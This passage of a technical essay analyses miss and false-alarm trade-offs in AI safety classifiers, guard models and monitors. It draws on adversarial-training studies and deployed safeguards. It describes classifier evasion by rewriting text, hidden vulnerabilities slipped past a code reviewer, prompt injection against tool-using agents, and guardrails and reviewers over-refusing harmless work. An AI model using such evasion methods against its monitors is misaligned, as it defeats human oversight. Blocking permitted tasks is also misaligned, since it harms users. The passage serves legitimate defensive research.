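- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the contractors' passages. Ziegler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that got past the classifier and had people label them, which gave another 12,514.
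- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 more.

After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary passage for each example they added, to keep the training set the same size.

The attackers looked only for misses, but labelers judged about two-thirds of the 18,910 adversarial passages harmless. These passages either read enough like injuries to fool a contractor or were paraphrases that no longer described an injury. Searching only for misses can therefore also supply some difficult harmless examples.

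### A threshold set by output quality

To choose the threshold, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare sentences from the filtered and unfiltered generators. A preference of 50% for the filtered sentences would mean that filtering had not made them worse. For each classifier, they took the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the preference was above 48%. All four thresholds were near 0.002.

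Requiring a detector to preserve output quality limits the harm that false alarms do, rather than their number. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler said his team needed a measure of this kind because a classifier that labels everything unsafe would otherwise score best. He thought output quality was a better-motivated measure than the false-alarm rate.

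They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious:

| Training data | Threshold | Misses | False-alarm rate | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 0.0017 | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| + handwritten attacks | 0.0021 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| + paraphrases | 0.0017 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 0.0018 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

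Each classifier flagged about ten harmless passages for every injurious one it caught. Readers hardly noticed these false alarms, because each one only made the generator try again. In use, the filter rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, so its main drawback was the extra computing time. Flagging everything would eliminate the final classifier's last two misses but add about 74,000 false alarms, which would be worthwhile only if one miss were at least as bad as about 37,000 false alarms.

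Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to such strict thresholds, which they say other text-generation tasks may not allow. For example, when a filter on users' requests rejects a harmless one, it cannot sample another to replace it.

With a deliberately pessimistic threshold, a guard classifier from 2026 caught 100% of harmful items instead of 85%, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 58.5%. Every remaining error was a false alarm, so false alarms rose from less than 20% of all test items to 41.5%. If half of the items were harmful, the share of harmless items it wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 83%. Only the threshold changed, so the classifier became no better at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

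### What adversarial training added

Redwood's first classifier, which had no adversarial training, missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages, as many as the last of the four classifiers. A difference of one miss between classifiers is well within chance. All four also had about the same ROC curve on ordinary text. The strict threshold therefore explains the low miss rate, which adversarial training did not measurably change.

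The first classifier missed a passage that clearly mentions a character's death, and the last one caught it. The last classifier's two misses were both ambiguous. In one, a character hears that he "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which could mean he was hurt, ill or drunk. But one clear case isn't enough to show that the last classifier was better.

Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to attack. Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed to find one new injurious passage that got through:

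| | First classifier | Last classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The time roughly doubled either way, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes). Each later classifier also caught more of the passages that had fooled the others. Passages that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier ones, which suggests that adversarial training was fixing old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

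The attacks that still worked against the last classifier also seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the passages that fooled later classifiers tended to describe indirect or implied injuries. That may partly reflect the contractors' habits. After about an hour with the tool, another member of the team fooled a classifier with a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

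Twenty-six minutes is little protection against a determined attacker, and Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for far higher reliability. He also thought they had probably made little progress against some other kinds of attack.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried changing the training objective directly. Ordinary log loss rewards a classifier equally for raising an injurious passage's score from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 100%. With a threshold of 2%, only the first change matters. They therefore wrote loss functions that focused on scores near the threshold and penalized misses more heavily. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the originals.

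This was an informal trial without careful measurements, but the result is plausible. If a new loss mainly raises all the scores, choosing a new threshold by the same quality test cancels the change. In image classifiers, the effect of class weights fades during training, but this is a less likely explanation because the fading took many passes through the data and Redwood's classifiers were trained for only one.

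### Attacks aimed at the wrong threshold

The contractors who produced the training data had to get a passage's score below 0.05, but the finished filter rejected anything above about 0.002. An injurious passage that scored 0.03 therefore counted as a successful attack during training, although the finished filter would have caught it. Only the contractors who attacked the finished classifiers had to reach the stricter threshold, so the doubled attack times were measured at the right threshold, but on classifiers that had trained partly on attacks that were too easy.

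The experiment did not test how much longer the attacks would have taken if the training attacks had also had to reach 0.002. Stronger examples might have covered failures that were missing from the training data, but they would have taken longer to write, so the same budget would have produced fewer of them.

Ziegler and colleagues describe one attack step by step, which gives a rough idea of how much work the strict threshold adds. The passage, in which someone faces a search through a hundred bodies, started with a score of 0.67. Edits lowered the score to 0.066 after 15 minutes and 0.006 after 19, and reaching 0.002 took four more minutes. If this attack is typical, the strict threshold would have added perhaps a fifth to the work, but it is a single example that the researchers chose for its interesting edits.

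The mismatch also matters for false alarms. About a quarter of harmless passages scored above the strict threshold of 0.002, and the attackers had no reason to look for them. Some of the harmless passages they submitted by mistake probably scored between 0.002 and 0.05, where the finished filter would have rejected them. Training on those may have reduced false alarms a little. A search for harmless passages that score just above 0.002 would have tested whether the filter could reject fewer of them while keeping its low miss rate.

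### Retraining only on misses

Redwood needed people to find and label every attack. A computer can do both when a simulation provides the correct answer, as in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018). A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, as a quadcopter's controller does. Phan and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether a system in a given state could reach an unsafe one, such as a crash, within a time limit. A miss is a dangerous state that the network classifies as safe.

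After training the network in the ordinary way, Phan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for states where the network's prediction differed most from the truth. The algorithm found both misses and false alarms, but they kept only the misses for retraining. They repeated the search and retraining until the algorithm found no more misses.

They prove that this process eventually eliminates misses, with high probability, under strong assumptions. For example, the network must correctly flag every dangerous state in its training data, and the search must find a miss whenever one exists. The theorem gives no useful limit on false alarms.

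For models of a nerve cell, a quadcopter and a helicopter, 5 to 10 rounds were enough to eliminate the misses, with a slight increase in false alarms. A model of a car's powertrain was harder. The search kept finding about 70 misses per round, and after 150 rounds some remained. Phan and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold of the original network from 0.5 to 0.34, without any retraining. Their error rates are shares of all the states tested, dangerous and safe together, so the table gives them as counts:

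| Powertrain network | Misses per 10,000 states | False alarms per 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 48 |
| Lower threshold only | 21 | about 70 |
| Retrained on misses | 15 | 289 |

The figure of about 70 follows from the change in accuracy. Lowering the threshold removed 12 misses and added roughly 22 false alarms, about two for each miss removed. Retraining removed 18 misses and added 241 false alarms, about 13 for each miss removed.

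That does not prove that retraining was worse, because removing the last few misses usually adds the most false alarms per miss. Lowering the threshold further might have cut the misses to 15 with fewer than 289 false alarms, or with more. Phan and colleagues do not compare the two methods at the same false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell whether retraining improved the ROC curve or only moved the network to another point on the same curve.

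For the nerve-cell model, a threshold of 0.06 removed all the misses in the test without retraining, but added about 47 false alarms per 10,000 states. A low threshold also eliminated the quadcopter network's misses. At least for these easier systems, a developer could get a similar result without an adversary.

### A larger penalty for missed ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, so a miss can be far more damaging than a false alarm. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) built this difference into a detector's training reward. They ran 1,000 ransomware programs from 30 families and 1,000 harmless programs in an isolated test environment. They recorded 103 features of each program's behavior, such as how it changed files and contacted other computers.

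The detectors were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its decisions. A correct answer earned +1 under both the symmetric and the asymmetric reward. The symmetric reward gave −1 for any mistake, while the asymmetric reward gave −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm.

The penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm, but Ferdous and colleagues calculate that a miss is effectively only twice as bad, because any wrong answer also loses the +1 for a correct one. A miss therefore leaves the detector 3 points worse off and a false alarm 1.5 points worse off. By the cost rule for thresholds, this is equivalent to flagging a program when the probability of ransomware reaches one third, instead of the one half that a symmetric reward would require. Reinforcement learning adds little beyond this lower threshold, since the detector's answer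 doesn't affect which program it sees next.

Their main comparison uses a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the reward for each possible answer and picks the higher. They trained it from three random starting points, called seeds. At the setting that worked best, the error rates were:

| Seed | Miss rate, symmetric | Miss rate, asymmetric | False-alarm rate, symmetric | False-alarm rate, asymmetric |
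|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 123 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 456 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Ferdous and colleagues emphasize the last row, where misses fell by 43% and false alarms rose by only 0.2 percentage points. In that run, the asymmetric reward reduced total errors from 21 to 17, so it seems to have made the detector better and not just more cautious. But over all three seeds, it avoided 14 misses and added 16 false alarms, and lowering the symmetric detector's threshold could easily have produced a similar trade.

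Averaged over all four learning algorithms and every setting, the miss rate fell by 26%, from 3.0% to 2.2%. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 43% reduction as this average. Misses fell for each algorithm, and the differences were statistically significant, so the reward had the intended effect.

The asymmetric reward's effect on the detector's underlying ability is less clear. Ferdous and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve (1 for a perfect detector) of 0.998 for the DDQN with the asymmetric reward, but give no figure for the symmetric one. Without both curves, nobody can tell how much of the improvement could have been achieved by changing the threshold alone.

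The comparison with conventional detectors has the same problem. The lowest miss rate among them was 2.5% of ransomware, from a simple neural network that flagged 1.2% of harmless programs. Its training weighted misses five times as heavily as false alarms, more than the asymmetric reward did, so the cost ratio alone can't explain the DDQN's advantage. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, also missed 2.5% but flagged only 0.6% of harmless programs, which left room to lower its threshold to catch more ransomware.

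The experiment had no attacker who adapted to the detector, and half of the programs were ransomware. Ferdous and colleagues call the 0.2-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate negligible. But if 100 of a million programs were ransomware, the change in the last row would catch, on average, less than one more ransomware program and add about 2,000 false alarms. Because a ransomware attack can cost more than a million dollars, that could still be worthwhile if each alarm led to an automatic check, but much less so if each alarm stopped someone's work.

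### Fewer misses at a fixed false-alarm rate

Holding the false-alarm rate constant shows whether a detector misses fewer attacks because it is better or only because its threshold is lower. *Adversarial Learning Game for Intrusion Detection in Quantum Key Distribution* (Mohamed and Al-Kuwari, 2026) uses this method in a simulation. Quantum key distribution lets two parties create a secret encryption key by exchanging pulses of light. In theory, eavesdropping leaves detectable traces, but real equipment has flaws that an eavesdropper can exploit while barely changing the usual error statistics.

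The detector reads statistics on each block of pulses, such as arrival times and how evenly the light sensors respond. If it raises an alarm, the block is discarded. The simulated attacker searches four families of attack for the most damaging attack that the detector misses. Physical limits restrict the search. For example, the attacker cannot shine a light brighter than the equipment's safe limit.

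Mohamed and Al-Kuwari define a loss that adds a fixed penalty for each false alarm. The penalty for a miss is a base amount plus an amount that grows with the damage to the secret key. The attacker searches for attacks that increase this loss, and the detector trains to reduce it, using honest blocks and the attacks collected so far. After each round of training, Mohamed and Al-Kuwari reset the threshold so that about 1% of honest blocks trigger an alarm.

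At first, the attacker got past the detector 18–24% of the time. After 5 to 7 rounds of training, the miss rate settled at 6–9%. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 1%, so a lower threshold cannot explain the improvement. The detector had become better at telling these attacks from honest traffic. These results do not show whether weighting misses by damage helped, because they only compare the detector before and after training.

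The final miss rates differ a great deal between attacks and between lengths of fiber:

| Attack | Missed at 50 km | Missed at 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding the light sensors | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Shifting the pulses' arrival times | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Splitting off extra photons | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Probing the equipment with light (Trojan horse) | 6.8% | 10.4% |

An eavesdropper who wanted only to avoid detection would choose the Trojan-horse attack. An ideal game would even out the miss rates across attacks, but that may not be possible here. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari attribute the higher miss rates to tight physical limits on the attacks involved, which make them faint enough to resemble normal signal loss.

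In this system, misses and false alarms both reduce the amount of usable secret key, so Mohamed and Al-Kuwari could look for the false-alarm rate that preserved the most key. They found it was about 1%. Without a detector, the attacks cut the key to 60–75% of the normal amount at 50 km and 45–65% at 100 km. With the detector, the system kept 82–92% while discarding about 1.2% of its traffic. Operators of AI monitors rarely have a common unit like usable key for comparing a missed attack with an interrupted user.

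## Experiments on guard models trained against an adapting attacker

A language model can search for attacks, which Redwood's contractors did largely by hand, and training can make it a better attacker as the detector improves. Several papers from 2026 describe detectors and agents trained this way. In some, the attacker also tries to cause false alarms, while in others it only tries to get harmful items through. Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of the prediction that symmetric games even out the two error rates.

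### DuoGuard's push toward balance

Deng and colleagues trained a guard model, DuoGuard, in the symmetric game described earlier, where a generator rewrites labeled texts and only the rewrites that fool the guard model join the training data. This rule pushes the miss rate and the false-alarm rate toward each other.

Suppose a share π of the original texts is harmful, and the guard model misses a share m of the harmful rewrites and flags a share f of the harmless ones. Deng and colleagues generate eight rewrites per text, so each round adds 8πm harmful and 8(1−π)f harmless examples per original text. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless originals, a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, one round adds 1,600 harmful examples and 400 harmless ones. This raises the harmful share of the training set from 50% to 65%, so retraining weights misses nearly twice as heavily relative to false alarms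 as before.

The push stops at equal error rates only if half of the original texts are harmful. In the running example, where harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful ones N(3,1), training on a fixed mix with 20% harmful items gives 15% misses and 2.5% false alarms. If the loop runs until new examples dominate the training set, the rates settle at about 9.7% and 4.4%, so the miss rate is still about twice the false-alarm rate. This calculation treats misclassified rewrites like any other examples of their class, although they are unusually hard.

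In the first round, DuoGuard's synthetic data seems to have shifted toward languages in which the guard model was weaker. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the synthetic data, while German went from 4.5% to 35%. The model had been weaker in German and Spanish, and its scores improved most in those languages. The shift may also reflect how many rewrites Deng and colleagues requested in each language.

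A rewrite can also change the guard model's answer by changing the meaning of the text. If a rewritten threat no longer threatens anyone, "safe" is the right answer, and training on the original "harmful" label would teach the guard model to raise false alarms. Deng and colleagues therefore had a language model rate the harmfulness of each rewrite from 1 to 5. They generally kept rewrites of safe texts that scored 2 or less and rewrites of harmful texts that scored 3 or more.

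### What the convergence proof covers

Deng and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their game converges. The two sides play

min over p_θ of max over p_φ of E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β·KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

Here p_θ is the guard model, p_φ is the generator's distribution over rewrites x̃, and p_ref is the generator before training. The KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved from p_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The objective is convex in the guard model's probabilities and concave in the generator's, so there is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

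The generator's best response is to multiply the original probability of each rewrite by e^(loss/β) and rescale the results to sum to 1. The guard model's best response is again to report true probabilities. If β is large enough, each round of alternating between these two responses shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by at least a constant factor.

"Large enough" is a severe condition. The proof assumes a finite set of possible rewrites, each of which appears with probability at least α, so α can't exceed one divided by the number of rewrites. With just 1,000 possible rewrites, the proof requires β to be above 8,000. At that value, the generator would hardly be adversarial, because it would make a rewrite only 0.06% more likely if the guard model gave the rewrite's correct label a probability of 1%. The real loop may well converge with a much smaller β, but this theorem doesn't guarantee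 it.

The theorem also does not imply balanced errors. Adding misclassified examples pushes the errors toward balance, but the idealized game omits this step and keeps the mix of harmful and harmless texts fixed.

The test results don't settle the matter either, because they are F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number. DuoGuard, with half a billion parameters, averaged 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. It scored 86.1 against 70.1 on BeaverTails, whose training set was part of DuoGuard's training data, but 82.3 against 88.4 on XSTest, which checks whether models overreact to safe prompts that sound dangerous. Deng and colleagues had wanted to reduce that kind of false alarm, but the lower F1 could also come from more misses.

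### A code reviewer attacked from both sides

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates. Its training method, PRPO, pits an attacker that edits software against a reviewer that decides whether each edit introduces a security weakness. The attacker has to hide a weakness of a known type in a working change in 70% of the training scenarios, and write a harmless change in the other 30%. A program then builds and tests the edited software and tries to exploit it, so the correct label doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

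The attacker gets zero reward for an edit that fails these checks. For any other edit, its reward is one minus the average probability that four reviewers give to the correct label. The attacker can therefore increase its reward by making harmless changes look suspicious as well as by hiding weaknesses.

Leaving out a term for locating the weakness, which applies only in a second version of the task, the reviewer's reward is

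R = (1/π_y)·[s(p_y) − λ·1(false alarm)], with s(p) = ½·(1 − (1−p)²)

where π_y is the share of training scenarios with the correct label y, p_y is the probability that the reviewer gives to that label, and 1(false alarm) is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π_y gives the two classes equal total weight. Since harmless changes are the rarer class here, one false alarm counts 2.3 times as much as one miss, even before the penalty λ. For a reviewer that is always fully confident, the average reward is

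1 − ½·FNR − (½ + λ)·FPR

which is balanced accuracy minus an extra charge for false alarms. Dual ascent raises λ whenever the false-alarm rate exceeds 10% and lowers it otherwise. The prompt also tells the reviewer to "prefer precision", so three separate choices in the design discourage false alarms, and none limits misses.

In training, the penalty λ settled near 0.02. Even this small value moves the threshold noticeably, because a reviewer whose estimate is only slightly above 50% loses very little by reporting just under 50%. Pahwa and colleagues put the threshold at a probability of about 0.79, but their formula gives about 0.62 when λ is 0.02, and 0.79 would require a λ of 0.2. By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.62 treats one false alarm as about 1.65 times as bad as one miss when the classes are equally common.

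Adversarial training lowered the reviewer's miss rate from 34% to 14% and its false-alarm rate from 34% to 12% on the application used for training. On four applications that it had not been trained on, written in other programming languages, balanced accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.8%. With false alarms held at 10% on those applications, the detection rate rose from 42.4% to 53.0%, so the reviewer had become better at telling the two kinds of change apart.

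In the same results, balanced accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. With adversarial training, the reviewer catches 53.0% of weaknesses at a 10% false-alarm rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 64.8% at its own threshold. Without adversarial training, it would reach 66.2% at the same false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold alone would therefore have raised the untrained reviewer's balanced accuracy by 6.9 points, slightly more than the 5.5 points from adversarial training alone. A developer could find this threshold using only harmless changes from the new application, which are usually easy to collect.

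The attacker had to adapt for the training to work well. When Pahwa and colleagues trained the reviewer against an attacker that never changed, its balanced accuracy on the new applications reached only 60.8%. The fully trained reviewer reached 62.3% on weaknesses from an attacker it had not seen in training, though on a different set of scenarios.

### Limiting misses instead

The same method could limit misses by moving the penalty to the other error:

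R = (1/π_y)·[s(p_y) − λ·1(miss)], with λ ← max(0, λ + η(FNR − α))

Here α is again the miss limit and η is the step size. For a fully confident reviewer, the average reward is 1 − (½ + λ)·FNR − ½·FPR, so false alarms still reduce it.

This version penalizes the reviewer only when it reports a probability below 50%, so the reviewer can avoid the penalty by reporting exactly 50%. If λ is 12, its best strategy is to report 50% for every change whose true probability of a weakness is between 1% and 50%. Operators then could not tell which of those flags were urgent, and raising the threshold later would remove all of them at once. The original penalty also bunches scores, just below 50%, but over a much narrower range. Instead, multiplying s(p_y) by 1 + 2λ for harmful changes keeps the weights on the two error rates the same under full confidence, and keeps the reviewer's scores in the right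 order.

How many false alarms would a miss limit cause? Pahwa and colleagues did not train a reviewer this way, but their error rates allow a rough estimate if its scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread:

| Miss limit | False alarms, training application | False alarms, new applications |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 47% |
| 1% | 53% | 83% |

A limit on misses that seems strict but practical on familiar software would make the reviewer flag most harmless changes in other software. Even with a limit on false alarms, most alarms can be false when weaknesses are rare. At the 84% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate that Pahwa and colleagues report for the training application, only 7.8% of alarms would be real if 1% of changes contained a weakness.

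### Missed prompts and harmful answers

Pahwa and colleagues also used PRPO to train a guard model that screens prompts before they reach an AI assistant. They measured attack success, the share of prompts that get past the guard model and draw a harmful answer. This is lower than the guard model's miss rate because the assistant sometimes refuses harmful prompts that the guard model lets through. The share of safe prompts refused includes both the guard model's false alarms and the assistant's own refusals.

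On WildGuardTest (1,725 prompts, about half of them harmful), the attack success rate was 36.0% with no guard model, 9.2% with an ordinarily trained one, and 4.6% after PRPO. Refusal rates on XSTest's 250 safe prompts were 2.1%, 3.5% and 3.8%, respectively. PRPO added less than one refusal on average, so refusing more safe prompts can't explain the drop in attack success, at least on prompts like these.

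These figures also give a rough idea of the guard model's own errors. If the harmful prompts it misses are as likely as other harmful prompts to draw a harmful answer, it missed about 26% of harmful prompts (9.2/36.0) before PRPO and 13% (4.6/36.0) afterward. To account for the total refusals, it must have blocked about 1.4% of XSTest's safe prompts before and 1.7% afterward.

| Detector | Who wrote the harmless training items | Misses, start → end | False alarms, start → end |
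|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | The attacker | 34% → 14% | 34% → 12% |
| Jailbreak guard model | A fixed collection | about 26% → 13% | about 1.4% → 1.7% |

The jailbreak attacker rewrote only harmful requests, since it earned a reward only when the assistant gave a harmful answer. Nothing in this game pushed the guard model's false alarm rate toward its miss rate, and the miss rate ended about seven times as high. The code reviewer's attacker worked on both classes, and the reviewer's two error rates ended close together, so both detectors fit the pattern the theory predicts.

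It is weak evidence, though. The reviewer's error rates were already equal at the start, so training only kept them close. Its attacker also couldn't choose the share of harmful changes, and that choice is what makes the error rates equal in the minimax game. Equal weights and a roughly symmetric ROC curve would produce much the same result without an attacker. The two detectors also did different jobs, and the guard model's errors were measured on two unrelated sets of prompts. A better test would start with one guard model whose error rates were far apart and train two copies, letting the attacker rewrite harmless items for only one of them.

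Training against an adapting attacker also helped when Pahwa and colleagues had their final attacker write new prompts against several guard models. The attacker succeeded 27.8% of the time against WildGuard, an existing guard model, 18.6% against one trained with a fixed attacker, and 9.3% against one trained with an adapting attacker.

### Payoffs for an agent that can fail safely

An agent that uses tools has more options than a detector. If a web page contains hidden instructions, the agent can follow them, abandon the task, or ignore them and finish the job. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an agent with a different payoff for each outcome:

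- 1 for completing the task without being compromised
- −0.2 for failing the task without being compromised
- −1 for being compromised, whether or not it completed the task.

The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a compromise and at most 0.05 otherwise. It receives no reward for making the agent fail at its task, so this game creates no direct pressure toward refusals.

The agent's choices depend on the differences between payoffs, which make a false alarm worse than a miss here, even though the payoff for a compromise is five times as bad as the payoff for a safe failure. Suppose the agent can't tell whether an instruction is malicious and must either follow it or stop. If the instruction is malicious with probability q and following it otherwise completes the task, following it earns 1 − 2q on average. Stopping earns −0.2, so the agent should stop only if q is at least 60%. In the terms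 of the cost rule, stopping needlessly loses 1.2, and a compromise that stopping would have prevented loses 0.8. To make the agent stop at a 1% risk, the payoff for a compromise would have to be −119.

This calculation applies only when the agent can't separate the malicious instruction from the task. When it can, ignoring the instruction and finishing the job is better than stopping, and the payoffs reward learning to do that. The results suggest that the agent mostly did. On 1,187 test cases with an adaptive attacker, the outcomes were:

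| Stage of training | Compromised | Completed safely | Failed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% | 19.1% |
| After the adversarial game | 25.8% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| After learning from demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% | 23.5% |

During the game, compromises fell by 15.5 percentage points, and safe completions rose by almost as much. In the last stage, Zhang and colleagues used the trained attackers against stronger AI models, then trained the agent on the cases where those models had completed the task safely. This stage eliminated nearly all of the remaining compromises, and safe failures rose by about 4 points.

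The game contributed to this last step. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained agent the same number of demonstrations collected under fixed attacks, attacks still compromised it 15.0% of the time. Demonstrations collected under the trained attackers reduced this to 6.0%, and starting from the agent that had played the game reduced it to about 0.2%. With four attackers making two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

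The agent failed 19.5% of tasks even without an attack, so most of its safe failures were probably due to ordinary errors on the task rather than false alarms. The final 0.2% and 23.5% therefore can't be treated as a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, or used to check the prediction about balanced errors. They also don't isolate the effect of the payoffs, because the main comparisons all use the same payoffs.

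### Refusals after training on attacks alone

Training on attacks alone never penalizes a refusal, so developers add harmless examples, but easy ones may not be enough. Pahwa and colleagues took their guard model's harmless prompts from a collection of safe requests that resemble attacks. They report that when they used plain harmless prompts instead, refusals of borderline requests rose steadily as the guard model caught more of the harmful requests. A guard model trained with plain harmless prompts can stay within a limit on false alarms during training, because those prompts rarely trigger any, and still refuse many borderline requests in use.

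A side experiment shows how easily a scoring rule can favor rejecting everything. Pahwa and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed and let an attacker and a code reviewer learn by writing notes to themselves. The reviewer earned 2 points for catching a weakness, 1 for passing a harmless change and nothing for a mistake. Over 36 rounds, it caught 11 of 20 weaknesses and wrongly rejected 4 of 16 harmless changes, which earned it 34 points. Rejecting every change would have earned 40. They attribute the reviewer's restraint to the underlying model's tendencies, and a reviewer trained directly on these scores might well have found the higher-scoring strategy.

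Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) faced the same incentive in *FORK*. Their guardrail checks each action an agent proposes, and it learns by revising written instructions over four rounds against an attacker that does the same. Each training scenario pairs a harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting, such as two changes to the same scheduled payment, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking every action of a certain type. The system chooses opponents by attack success alone, so Man and colleagues test every version of the guardrail separately on harmless tasks with no attacker. They note that rejecting everything would look optimal without that test.

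On FORK-World, a set of 677 scenarios with an adaptive attacker, the final guardrail cut the attack success rate from 78.4% to 14.1%, averaged over three agents, and the agents still completed more than 85% of harmless tasks. But the scoring is lenient toward false alarms, because each scenario gets five attempts and a task counts as completed if any of them succeeds. A guardrail that wrongly blocked a task half the time, at random, would still appear to allow it 97% of the time. The same rule is strict for attacks, because one success in five attempts counts against the guardrail.

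Man and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm from each false alarm. When their guardrail blocks an action, it sends an explanation that can help the agent find an acceptable way to finish the job, but the attacker can read it too. Attack success was 30.3% when the guardrail explained nothing and 39.3% when its explanations followed hand-written rules. With the learned instructions, attack success was 31.1%, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more of their harmless tasks. If an agent can recover from a false alarm, c_F is lower, and the operator can use a stricter guardrail.

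The number of false alarms also depends on the model that applies the instructions. Man and colleagues gave the same instructions to different guardrail models and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with fixed attacks. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 87.6% of harmless tasks both with no guardrail and with Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail. With the smaller Qwen3-32B as the guardrail, it completed only 75.3%. Qwen3-32B's refusals prevented almost no harm, because the attacks succeeded only 0.1% of the time even without a guardrail.

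## Deployed safeguards and the errors their operators limit

Companies that deploy safeguards tend to limit false alarms first and then catch as many attacks as they can within that limit. People who argue from safety usually recommend limiting misses first. Companies start with false alarms because real traffic contains so few attacks that even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms, and because they can count false alarms, whereas most misses go unnoticed.

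### The workload behind a 1% error rate

Suppose a monitor checks a million items, 100 of them harmful, with miss and false-alarm rates of 1% each. It catches 99 harmful items, misses one and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flag in 102 is real. Eliminating misses would add only one real flag. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument in 2000 about intrusion detection, the search for attackers in computer networks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, cites it as a reason to judge detectors by the share of attacks they find within a fixed number of false alarms a day. Canale simulated a company with 200 staff and about 415,000 logged events a day, and set the limit at ten false alarms a day. Without that limit, rules that match known attack patterns found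 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. They found none within the limit. A method that combines signals about the same person or device, and gives less weight to rules that fire often, found 49% within the limit.

A fixed daily limit on false alarms becomes stricter as traffic grows. Ten a day is about 0.0024% of the events in the simulation, but would be about 0.00024% with ten times as many events. When Canale multiplied staff and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one detection pipeline found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%.

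Reviewers may also stop paying attention when nearly every alarm is false (alarm fatigue). Canale cites *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study of security analysts' views by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic. A study of views can't measure how many real alarms analysts overlook. If tired reviewers dismissed a fifth of the real alarms, the 1% miss rate in the example would rise to about 21%. Lowering the threshold could then let more attacks through.

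### What happens after a flag

The effect of 9,999 false alarms depends on what each flag triggers. Logging them takes almost no effort but prevents no harm at the time. Sending them to a second classifier uses some computing time. If a person spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 1,670 hours. If the monitor blocks each item, 9,999 harmless requests go unanswered.

Safeguards also delay every request they check, including those they don't flag. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) include this delay in their measure of lost usability. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they compare. Because of the delay, an operator might prefer a fast monitor with slightly more false alarms to a slow one with fewer.

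A safeguard can also send a query to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, queries that triggered the model's safeguards went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful and 5% triggered the safeguards, at most 1 in 500 of the sessions that triggered them would be harmful. That many false alarms might be acceptable if users still get a somewhat worse answer, but much less so if they get a refusal.

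The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends this choice. He argues that customers should compare getting Opus 5% of the time with getting it all of the time, because Anthropic would not have offered them Fable without safeguards. That is a good reason to use Fable despite the false alarms, but it doesn't establish where the threshold should be, since a release with fewer false alarms might also have been safe enough. The 5% is also an average, and a biologist will trigger a biology safeguard far more often than a novelist.

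Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Either a better classifier or just a higher threshold could produce that drop.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, the company chose a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity and kept blocking some harmless uses because the new model is better at hacking. The cost formula supports this reasoning, since a miss does more damage when the model behind the monitor is more capable. The card also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

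### The weights behind Gemini's probes

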